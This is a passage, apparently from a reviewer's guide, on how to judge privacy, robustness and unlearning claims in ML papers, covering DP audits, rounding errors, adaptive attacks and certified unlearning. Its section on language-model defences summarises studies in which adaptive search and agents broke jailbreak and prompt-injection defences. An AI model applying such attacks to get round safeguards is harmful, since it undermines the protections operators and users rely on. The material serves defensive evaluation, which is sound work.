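If the audit had found no violation, that would not have proved that the code matches the theorem, because an audit tries only one or a few attacks on one or a few pairs of datasets.

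### Shuffled batches

Epsilon also depends on how the program picks its batches. The usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, where each record joins each batch independently with a small probability. If a pass through the data has 100 batches and the probability is 1 in 100, a given record appears in none of them 37% of the time. The attacker doesn't know which batches used the record, if any did, and this uncertainty allows a smaller epsilon. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, because this runs faster. Every record is then used exactly once in each pass.

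*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) examined two papers that shuffled their data but reported the epsilon for Poisson sampling. One paper said so, but the other didn't mention shuffling, and Annamalai and colleagues found it by reading the code. They audited all 101 combinations of settings from the two papers and found substantially more leakage than reported in about two-thirds of them. The largest gap was for a language model with a reported epsilon of 3.00, where the audit gave a lower bound of 12.73. For one image classifier, the reported epsilon was 6.24 and the lower bound was 6.39.

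These audits attacked a stripped-down version of training, with the same noise, batches and number of passes, rather than the published models. They assumed an attacker who dictates the gradient of every record, which would make a real model useless. Differential privacy covers even that attacker, so the reported epsilon was wrong as a guarantee. The audits don't measure how much an ordinary attacker could learn from the published models.

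Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs with weaker attackers. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with shuffled batches of 100 and a reported epsilon of 1:

| Gradients the attacker controls | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|
| The target record's | Below 1 |
| The target's, and one record's in each of the other batches | 3.55 |
| Every record's | 4.06 |

The last row comes from the stripped-down version. The mismatch between shuffling and the accounting is the same in all three rows, but an auditor who tried only the weakest attacker would have passed the system. The middle attacker does much better than the weakest because the gradients planted in the other batches point the opposite way, which makes the target's batch stand out. The gap also shrinks as batches grow. With batches of 1,000, a similar audit gave only 0.96.

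Sometimes the mistake is the order of two commands, such as cutting the data into batches before shuffling it. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for non-private training and found about 10,800 files that shuffled first and another 290 that batched first, which keeps the same records together every time. When they made this mistake in private training with a reported epsilon of 0.1, the audited lower bound on epsilon rose from 0.09 to 1.00. A reviewer can find the mistake by reading one line of code, whereas only one of the study's three attackers, the one who controls every gradient, could detect it.

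### Record and replay

An audit that finds a violation shows that something is wrong but not where. Re:cord-play, the tool that Cebere and colleagues released in 2026, looks inside the program instead and needs only two runs:

1. Run the program on a dataset. At every step that adds noise, save the input, the settings, the noisy output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run it again on a neighbouring dataset. At every noise step, save the new input but return the noisy output from the first run.
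3. Compare the two runs. The inputs to each noise step may differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, and everything outside the noise steps should be identical.

The third step works because the program received the same noisy outputs both times. If it still behaves differently, it must be using private data that bypassed the noise.

In the paper's example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. On datasets with three and four records, the inputs to the noise step are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the tool reports an error and the call that caused it.

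Most of the bugs that Cebere and colleagues found are just as simple once someone points to the line:

| Library and method | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Calculates a sensitivity from the bottom of a feature's range and ignores the top | For ages from 0 to 100, the sensitivity comes out as 0 instead of 10,000, so the program adds no noise |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Reads the list of possible labels from the private data | A diagnosis that only one patient has appears in the list |
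| Private-PGM, JAM | Uses a sensitivity of 2 where it should be 4 | The step can use twice its share of epsilon |
| MOSTLY AI | Counts two noise steps as one | Those steps cost 2ε, but the program reports ε |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Uses a noise formula that can reach zero | The program can release exact values |

Someone seems to have introduced the JAM bug when moving the method into a new package, because the original research code has the correct value. Checking the code published with the paper would not have protected people who use the package.

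The paper's headline figure is 13 violations, but its summary lists 12 faults, in 8 of the 12 libraries. One of those faults makes the software overstate the privacy loss, which doesn't harm anyone's privacy. There may be more bugs, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first one they found in each method. They reported the bugs to the maintainers, so current versions may behave differently.

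Some of these are bugs only under certain definitions of neighbouring datasets. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, uses the exact number of records when it sets up training. That leaks information if neighbours differ by one added person, but not if they differ by replacing one person's record with another's, which keeps the number of records the same.

Re:cord-play checks only the pairs of datasets it is given, and a developer has to mark the noise steps and the values that should not change. It also assumes that the noise steps and the accounting rules are correct, so it would not catch shuffled batches reported as Poisson sampling. A slower mode tests the noise steps by running each one many times on the two saved inputs and estimating its leakage statistically. If the tool reports a violation, the program has a real fault, but a clean result, like a passed audit, does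 not prove that the program has none.

### Rounding errors

The rounding errors that threaten robustness certificates can also break the privacy guarantee of Laplace noise. Ilya Mironov showed this in 2012, as de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*.

A program can make Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing a sign at random. Suppose the random number could only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The noise would then have a size of 1.386, 0.693, 0.288 or 0. The program might publish 5.288 if the true count is 5, or 5.307 if it is 6. No output can come from both counts, so anyone who sees 5.307 knows that the count is 6. A real program has far more random numbers to draw from, but some outputs remain impossible, and the true count determines which ones.

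One repair is to add whole-number noise, using exact arithmetic throughout. For a count that one person can change by 1, the noise takes the value z with probability

$$\Pr[z] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\;e^{-\varepsilon|z|} .$$

Every whole number can now come from either count, and changing the count by 1 changes each number's probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The US Census Bureau uses sampling algorithms of this kind.

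Rounding can affect the radius in a robustness certificate. The spam filter's radius of 10/5 = 2 is computed exactly, but with weights like 0.1, which a computer can't store exactly in binary, the computed radius can be slightly too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein searched the thin shell between the true radius and the computed one. Their attack changed the label more than half the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% of the time on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, and up to 15% on a neural network, though the certificates allowed no failures. For these rates, they measured the length of the change with ordinary computer arithmetic, which can round it down. With a strict upper bound on the length, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

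Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a program meant to determine whether any permitted change to an image alters a network's label. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, used the program to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and then adjusted the pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until rounding error changed the label. They tried 64 images on five ways of running the same network and refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. One routine that gives up some accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of them. A certificate that holds on one machine can therefore fail on another that runs the same model.

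These attacks need an image very close to the limit of what the verifier will certify, so we can infer little from them about images well within that limit. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard designed a network that made CROWN give a wrong result too. This matters to anyone who relies on a verifier to check a model downloaded from a stranger.

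Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found errors from 10⁻¹³ to 1,000, depending on the model and data, and could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every calculation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The limits also have to cover rounding in the routine that runs the model, so a reviewer should ask which software and hardware a certificate applies to. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

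### Verified code

SampCert, which de Medeiros and colleagues built at Amazon and New York University, connects the proof to the program that runs. It contains more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. They prove that its samplers produce whole-number Laplace and Gaussian noise with exactly the right probabilities, and that this noise gives the stated privacy. They also prove the rules for adding up privacy losses over several steps, and that a histogram and a version of the sparse vector technique are private. The verified Gaussian sampler runs more than twice as fast as one written by the researchers who designed the algorithm, partly because the proofs let the developers switch between two methods without worrying about new bugs.

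Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers but, when the paper came out, had not deployed the verified queries, which were harder to fit into its existing database. The surrounding software therefore still has to set the noise scale correctly. A perfect sampler would not have prevented the error in Backpropagation Clipping, because the program set the wrong scale. SampCert's queries prevent this mistake, since Lean rejects them without a proof of the sensitivity.

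SampCert doesn't support floating-point algorithms in practice, which excludes private training of neural networks as people normally run it. It also doesn't rule out timing leaks, where an attacker learns something from how long the program takes. Finally, a reviewer has to trust the translation from Lean into a language that other software can use. One route adds only 57 lines of C++ to what the reviewer must trust. Amazon took a different route, translating the code into a second verification language and then into Python. Both routes depend on a good source of random bytes.

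Researchers have verified certification software too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that avoids floating-point arithmetic. Its developers also found two coding bugs in an earlier certifier. One affected models with small weights, so someone who chose a model's starting weights could make the model look far more robust than it was.

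### Which checks a reviewer can afford

Few reviewers have time for all of these checks, but the quick ones catch a surprising number of problems. The GPU times below come from the papers, and the other times are rough guesses.

| Effort | Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of reading | How the program picks batches, where it averages the loss, and which datasets count as neighbours | Shuffling reported as Poisson sampling, or a division in the wrong place |
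| An hour and one short training run | Whether the batch gradient is ever longer than the batch size times the sensitivity | Far too little noise, as in Backpropagation Clipping |
| A day or two | Re:cord-play on a small invented dataset | Wrong sensitivities and private data that bypasses the noise |
| About 8 GPU hours | An audit with 1,000 small models | Large violations, whatever their cause |
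| 17 hours on a machine with four GPUs | An audit of a small network with a million observations and an attacker who controls some gradients | Smaller violations, such as the effect of shuffling |
| Months, by the authors | Verified code | Any error in the part that the proof covers |

Nobody will train 1,000 copies of a large language model for a review. Some audits need only one training run, but Annamalai and colleagues decided against them because the bounds these audits give for DP-SGD are too loose. A reviewer can ask the authors to run the same code on a small network, where a bug such as an extra division by the batch size is still present and takes much less compute to find.

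Every check in the table requires the code. Tramèr and colleagues credit the developers of Backpropagation Clipping for releasing code that reproduced every aspect of the paper, which made the bug much easier to find. If a submission has no code, the reviewer should ask the authors to claim privacy only for the algorithm as printed, not for the models they trained.

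## Attacking the defence with knowledge of how it works

Many defences have no proof, and the main evidence for them is an experiment in which an attack failed. The attack may have failed because the defence works or because the researchers attacked it badly, and the reported accuracy looks the same either way. A reviewer therefore has to judge the attack as well as the defence.

Suppose the designer of the spam filter from the first section now rounds a and b to whole numbers before computing the score. A tiny change to either number usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it never moves. The designer can truthfully report that a standard attack failed. But a spammer who knows about the rounding can follow the gradient of the original formula instead, which gets the email through after a change of about 1.88. Rounding improved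 the filter's test result but weakened the filter. The shortest change that works is now just over 1.58, whereas the original filter withstood every change shorter than 2.

### What a small evaluation contains

An adaptive evaluation can be small, but it should attack every step an input passes through. The sparse Fourier defence looked strong because its designers attacked the network without the recovery step.

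Preprocessing often includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) get around such steps by running the real step to compute the output, but replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

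If the defence uses random numbers, the attack should average its gradient over several draws, because a change to the input tuned to one draw may fail on the next. One defence switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Its designers had tested it with a single attack step based on a single draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten draws at every step and reduced its accuracy to zero. Another team had dismissed an attack that covers many random resizings of an image as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one, and the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

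The attack also needs a suitable loss, which is the number it maximises. Suppose a defence classifies images and uses a detector to reject suspicious ones. An attack succeeds only if the image gets a wrong label and passes the detector. If the loss adds a score for each condition, it can keep rising as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label, even though the detector still rejects the image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls such a loss inconsistent, because an attack could maximise it and still fail.

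The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues adds tests of the attack itself. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, and the same attack should succeed against a similar model without the defence. An image should also count as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. If one attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a second breaks the other 50, accuracy is 50% under each attack but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

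### Warning signs

A reviewer can often spot a weak attack without running any code. Giving attackers more options or more information can't make their best attack worse, so if a paper reports that an attack did worse with more of either, that attack was usually weak.

| Result in the paper | Why it suggests a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
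| Random noise finds errors that the main attack misses | The main attack searches the same region with more information |
| The adaptive attack does no better than the ordinary one | Knowing the defence should help, unless the ordinary attack was already close to the best possible |
| A single large step beats many small ones | An attack with many steps should be able to improve on the first |
| An attacker who sees only the model's outputs beats one who sees the whole model | The second attacker could ignore the extra information |
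| A larger limit on the changes does not raise the success rate | Every change within the smaller limit is still available |

These signs show that a test was weak, but the defence may still work. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist.

The published results for thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, contained one of these signs. The defence turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model to classify attacked images correctly. They reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% on images prepared to fool a different model. Athalye and colleagues used a better gradient to cut the 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

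### The 2018 and 2020 studies

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences in the 2018 study. All nine came from papers at that year's ICLR conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design gave the usual attacks no useful direction to follow. Some used steps like rounding, some used randomness, and some had such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

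Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's own threat model and reduced six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients to between 0% and 9% accuracy. One of the six was a method for detecting altered images, which its developers said they had not intended as a defence. Against the seventh, Defense-GAN, the attack worked only 45% of the time. The other two defences in the study used adversarial training, and the researchers could not lower the accuracy claimed for either. One of those claims was only about 16%, for changes half the usual size.

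The study left out two defences that came with proofs, so it gives no evidence about how well certified defences withstand attack. Only four of the nine defences it examined came with complete source code, and re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

Authors responded to this criticism by including adaptive attacks in their evaluations. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked thirteen of the newer defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The researchers chose the defences to cover different ideas, so the thirteen aren't a random sample, but the researchers did not drop any after seeing the results. The teams behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

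Many of the original papers reused an adaptive attack that had broken some earlier defence, with little change. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones in the papers and used only well-known techniques. Several papers also claimed that combining their method with adversarial training gave a stronger defence than either alone. Many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training by itself, because the designers had trained the model against a poor attack. A reviewer who sees the word "adaptive" should ask what the authors changed in the attack for this particular defence.

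### Sabre

Sabre filters each input before a neural network classifies it. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. They claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found warning signs in the published results for Sabre. Its reported accuracy was about 93% even when the attacker could change every pixel value by half its full range, which is enough to turn every image the same plain grey and leave any classifier guessing. On speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% with one. GPT-4 described both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the Sabre paper and told it which part to look at.

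The original code applied BPDA to a filter that had a usable gradient, replacing a good direction with a poor one. Diallo and Patras accepted that the first attack worked and then released three more versions of the code.

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA where it wasn't needed | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy |
| Second | A rounding function whose gradient points away from the errors | Add BPDA | 0% on CIFAR-10; the attack succeeds on 21% of MNIST digits |
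| Third | Rounding that makes the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding during the search | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | Unexplained, but following the gradient raises accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

Each change took one line of code. The second version kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, but simple rounding does better. Earlier researchers had used rounding to limit attacks to a 13% success rate.

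In their reply, Diallo and Patras explain that Sabre filters noisy inputs more heavily, which can improve accuracy because clean inputs contain some noise too. That may be why those particular attacks raised accuracy. But an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than accuracy without one. Diallo and Patras also accept the point about grey images in theory, but say that an attack might not find such a change. That is true, which is why a failed attack doesn't establish robustness.

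The Sabre team took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input, and left an attack designed for Sabre to future work. They considered attacks that do not use gradients to be outside their threat model. Carlini answers that the term has a standard meaning in the field, and that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them. Both answers are persuasive. A paper can limit its claim to a fixed list of attacks, but the Sabre paper did not state such a limit.

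It is also unclear which code produced the published results. Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras first said the rounding was a necessary part of the defence, but later said the code from the paper was the fourth version, which has no rounding.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is harder to judge because it comes with a theoretical argument. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. The defence adds random noise to an image, uses the model to remove it in many small steps, and then gives the result to an ordinary classifier to label. Two well-known versions are DiffPure and GDMP. GDMP also uses the input image to guide the noise removal.

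The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change. The removal is then meant to return an image from the natural distribution, the one that real photographs come from. Let x be the input and let the noisy image be y = √α x + √(1 − α) w, where w is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defence adds more. By Bayes' rule, an ideal purifier returns the natural image z with probability proportional to

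$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y-\sqrt{\alpha}\,z\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Here p(z) measures how common z is among natural images, and the exponential gives more weight to images closer to the input. An image that never occurs naturally has p(z) = 0, so an ideal purifier never returns it.

To do this, the purifier needs the score at every noise level. The score is the direction in which the likelihood of noisy natural images increases fastest. Nobody can calculate the true score for photographs, so the defence uses a neural network to estimate it. Training makes this network accurate on average over noisy natural images, but the argument holds only if the network is accurate on whatever images the attacker's input leads to. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that an attacker can exploit this network's errors like those of any other network.

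The noise also hides less of the attacker's change than it seems to. At a typical setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, and the noise in each pixel value is about five times as large as a change of 8/255 of the value's range. But an attacker who can make changes of that size can coordinate them across all 3,072 values in an image, so the total change in the chosen direction is about ten standard deviations of the noise. Randomized smoothing, which also relies on noise, can certify at most about 3.8 standard deviations with 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

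Even an ideal purifier can return a natural image of the wrong class. Suppose the only natural images were one cat and one dog, equally common. If an attacker moved the cat halfway towards the dog, the purifier would return the dog half the time. The defence therefore also requires natural images of different classes to be far enough apart.

### Re-testing the purifiers

A full gradient through all the purification steps takes more memory than most GPUs have, so early tests approximated it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a purification with fewer steps. DiffPure's accuracy dropped from 74.38% to 46.84%, and GDMP's from 75.59% to 24.06%. They also found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, so testing with AutoAttack alone would have overstated DiffPure's robustness.

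Kassis and colleagues found further faults in programs that were supposed to compute the full gradient. These programs save memory by recomputing intermediate steps, and the recomputed steps did not always match the originals. Some programs averaged too few random draws, and none included the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance. The omission mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% when the attack used the complete gradient, even though the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

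For DiffPure, the corrected gradient made less difference than Kassis and colleagues suggest. They report 48.05% accuracy when they purify each image once, compared with 62.11% in another recent study. But Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with a less compute-intensive approximation. With 256 test images, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is larger than the gap between those two attacks. The new attack used only 10 steps, though, compared with 200 for Lee and Kim's, so the better gradient may still have helped.

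Purifying each image only once during testing can by itself make the defence look safer than it is. If purification fails 20% of the time on some image, a single test has an 80% chance of counting the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times will succeed at least once 89% of the time. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified ten copies of each image and counted the defence as broken if any copy was misclassified. They also tested a majority vote over the ten.

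| Test on CIFAR-10 | DiffPure accuracy | GDMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient approximations | 74.38% | 75.59% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened purification | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one copy | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| The same, all ten copies must be right | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| The same, majority vote over ten copies | 39.45% | 16.8% |
| The same, majority vote over 128 copies, with a limit on visible change instead of pixel change | 2.73% to 3.13% | 0% to 0.39% |

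Requiring all ten copies to be right is very strict. The test checks ten copies after each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first failure, so the attacker gets up to 1,000 chances of a lucky draw. With all 1,000 chances, an image that purification gets wrong only 0.3% of the time would count as broken about 95% of the time. The majority vote is less sensitive to lucky draws. A reviewer could ask for a retest of each final image with fresh random numbers, as in a privacy audit.

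Kassis and colleagues say in their introduction that their methods reduce purification's robustness to roughly 0%. In the table, only the attack in the last row comes close to that. It limits how different the image looks, as measured by a model of human perception, but not how far each pixel value can move, so it can't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255. The attack still matters, because an attacker's main concern is usually whether people notice. Within the pixel limit, DiffPure with a majority vote kept 39.45% accuracy, so purification provides some protection there, but far less than the original tests suggested.

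### The theorem in DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that they say, in their abstract, refutes the core claim of purification. In the theorem as stated, an adaptive attack optimises the whole purification process, including the score network's weights, until the outputs suit the attacker.

In fact the weights stay fixed during an attack. The paper writes them as depending on the input, which makes a change of input look like a change to the model. What the proof establishes is more modest. Let Q(x) be the expected probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels after purifying x, and let M(x̂) be the probability that it gives to the true label of the purified image x̂. If everything is smooth, then

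$$\nabla Q(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x M(\hat{x})\right].$$

The attacker can average the gradients from many random purifications to estimate the direction that increases Q fastest. Averaging over more purifications gives a better estimate.

But the proof doesn't rely on any error in the score network, so the result would also hold for an ideal purifier. Nor does the proof show that Q can become large. A reviewer can test the argument on randomized smoothing, where the same proof applies even though no change shorter than the certified radius can overturn the majority vote. The theorem therefore supports a way of searching for attacks, but only the experiments provide evidence that the search succeeds.

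### Defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers often tested such defences on a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack that they had not adapted to the defence.

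Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive search raised this to over 95%. Against a model trained to resist prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Against a defence that relies on a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the check and 95% when they had full knowledge of it.

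These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one differently and picked the attack they thought most likely to work on it. They also gave themselves plenty of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand instead of relying on an automated judge. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Small changes to an attack can be enough to defeat a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes another team's test of a defence called Circuit Breakers, in which three changes to the original evaluation's attack raised the attack's success rate to 100%. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports a similar problem with a privacy defence, which reduced a membership inference attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.694 once the attacker adapted to the defence.

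Adaptive attacks are becoming possible to automate, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) said nobody could do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents could break 87% of image defences written as exercises and 37% of real ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 earlier methods, and proposes this kind of search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Authors who lack the time or skill to design an attack can increasingly get an agent to try.

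Some recent papers state more carefully what they tested. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only numbers from an attacker who knows the defence, and it names the one defence that would have taken too many resources to test with an adapted attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that sit outside the model and control which actions it can take. It describes their resistance to a strong adaptive attack as unknown.

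### What a failed attack is worth

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The attack must stay within the threat model, and someone has to confirm that its successes are real. How much a failed attack supports the claim depends on the attacker's effort and skill. For example, SmoothLLM's designers tried an adapted attack, but on a simplified stand-in for the defence, so its failure is fairly weak evidence of robustness.

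A paper should therefore report who carried out the attack, how much time and computing power they used, and which ideas they tried. Running the same attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken also helps. If it fails there too, the problem is probably the attack. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the contest, taken together, succeeded every time, so almost a third of those cases would have looked secure if tested only by automated search.

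A stronger attack won't expose every flaw in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a safety filter whose measured benefit depended on which text the evaluators let it read during scoring. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons under one choice of text and in none under another. A reviewer should ask whether the defence had any information during the test that it would not have in real use.

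Failed attacks are stronger evidence for a defence when skilled outsiders have made many of them. Adversarial training withstood the 2018 study, and Carlini still described it in 2024 as the basis of the best defences. A reviewer of a new defence usually has only the authors' own attacks as evidence, and should accept a claim no broader than those attacks support.

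## Reviewing a claim that data has been unlearned

The surest way to unlearn someone's data is to retrain the model without it, but few companies could afford to do that for every request. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Researchers therefore design cheaper procedures and try to show that the result is as good as retraining. Some support this with a theorem and others with an attack that failed, so reviewers of these papers need every check described so far.

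Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset and F the records to forget. An unlearning procedure U receives the trained model A(D), the data and the list F. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, use a standard definition. U is (epsilon, delta)-certified if there is a reference procedure R, which sees only the remaining data, such that for every F and every set O of possible models,

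$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,F)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(D\setminus F)\in O]+\delta ,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. The reference never sees the forgotten records, so a model that nobody can tell apart from the reference's output reveals almost nothing about them beyond what the remaining data reveals.

The definition doesn't require the reference to be accurate. A procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies the definition with epsilon at zero, because the reference can return zeros too. A paper that gives a certificate therefore also needs to report the model's accuracy, measured at the same epsilon.

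### A certificate for a convex model

Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, certify unlearning for a family of convex models. A model with a single weight w is enough to follow the method. Suppose the training loss on the remaining data is

$$L(w) = w^2 + \text{average logistic loss},$$

where logistic loss is the usual error score for yes-or-no predictions. The logistic part is convex and w² has a constant curvature of 2, so the slope of L rises by at least 2 for every unit that w increases.

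1. Start from the old weight and optimise on the remaining data until the slope is no larger than 0.01.
2. Turn the slope into a distance. The slope is zero at the weight that retraining would give, so the current weight is at most 0.01/2 = 0.005 away from it.
3. Add Gaussian noise wide enough to hide a gap of 0.005, and publish the result.

The reference procedure retrains exactly and adds noise from the same distribution. The two published weights then follow bell curves whose centres are at most 0.005 apart. A standard formula sets the noise's standard deviation at 0.005 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is 0.024 for ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. This calculation doesn't require knowing the retrained weight.

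This certificate covers one release. If the company publishes a new model after each of 100 requests, someone who collects them all can average out some of the noise, so the noise has to be √100 = 10 times wider. The company could instead reduce the error before adding noise. Shang and colleagues show that, for their models, one extra optimisation step per deletion is enough to cover the whole sequence. They also distinguish companies that keep a private, noise-free copy of the model from those that keep only what they publish. If a company keeps a private copy, the certificate doesn't hold against someone who obtains it.

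Step 2 fails for deep networks because a small gradient doesn't limit how far away the retrained model could be. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has two equally low minima, at −1 and 1. A model at 1 has a gradient of zero, but retraining might have ended at −1, a distance of 2 away. Hiding that gap would take noise with a width of 9.7, nearly ten times the size of the weight. Deep networks have many such minima.

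### Certificates for deep networks

One way around this is noisy fine-tuning, which Dolgova and Stich take from earlier work. It first shrinks the trained weights, if necessary, to within a distance C of zero, so any two starting models are at most 2C apart. It then trains on the remaining data, clipping each gradient and adding noise, until the noise has hidden which model it started from. The proof doesn't assume a convex loss.

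In Dolgova and Stich's test on CIFAR-10, a small image network's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, where guessing gives 10%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it. Noise is added to every weight at every step. In a network with 5 million weights, the length of the whole noise vector is about 2,200 times the size of the noise on any one weight.

Dolgova and Stich trace part of the problem to a guarantee that is stronger than necessary because it holds from every starting point. Suppose the procedure takes T steps and, starting from the trained model, produces an accurate model 90% of the time. If epsilon is 1 and delta is negligible, the same T steps starting from a random model fail at most e × 10% = 27% of the time. Those steps would then train an accurate model from scratch at least 73% of the time, so the procedure can't be both accurate and much faster than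 retraining.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves a more general result about unlearning procedures that ignore how the model was trained. Suppose such a procedure U is certified for every training algorithm. For any algorithm A and any record x that isn't in the dataset S, we can define an algorithm B that returns a blank model if x is in its data and otherwise behaves exactly like A.

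Since U also works for B, it must handle two requests. In one, the company trains B on S and uses U to remove F, so U receives the ordinary trained model. In the other, it trains B on S plus x and uses U to remove F plus x, so U receives a blank model. The remaining data is the same both times, and so is the reference. U must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of models from a blank model as from a trained one, so it makes no real use of the training already done.

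A security proof for a useful procedure must depend on the training algorithm. Some published proofs don't, and Gunn explains that they don't contradict this because they don't guarantee accuracy. Where those proofs apply, the methods are "essentially re-training in disguise". Gunn warns against relying on certified unlearning for privacy without also analysing whether the resulting model works.

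Dolgova and Stich make their proof depend on training by replacing the worst-case distance 2C with a bound on the actual distance between the original and retrained models. This bound should hold with probability 1 − ρ. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time, which leaves the noise on each weight unchanged but disturbs less of the network at each step. They report a much smaller loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

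They state that the certificate is conditional on the distance, which they estimate in their experiments. A reviewer should ask how they estimate it, because the obvious way is to retrain the model, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. The value of ρ matters too. If there is a 1% chance that the models are further apart than the bound, an unconditional guarantee would need a delta of about 0.01, a thousand times the 0.00001 used above.

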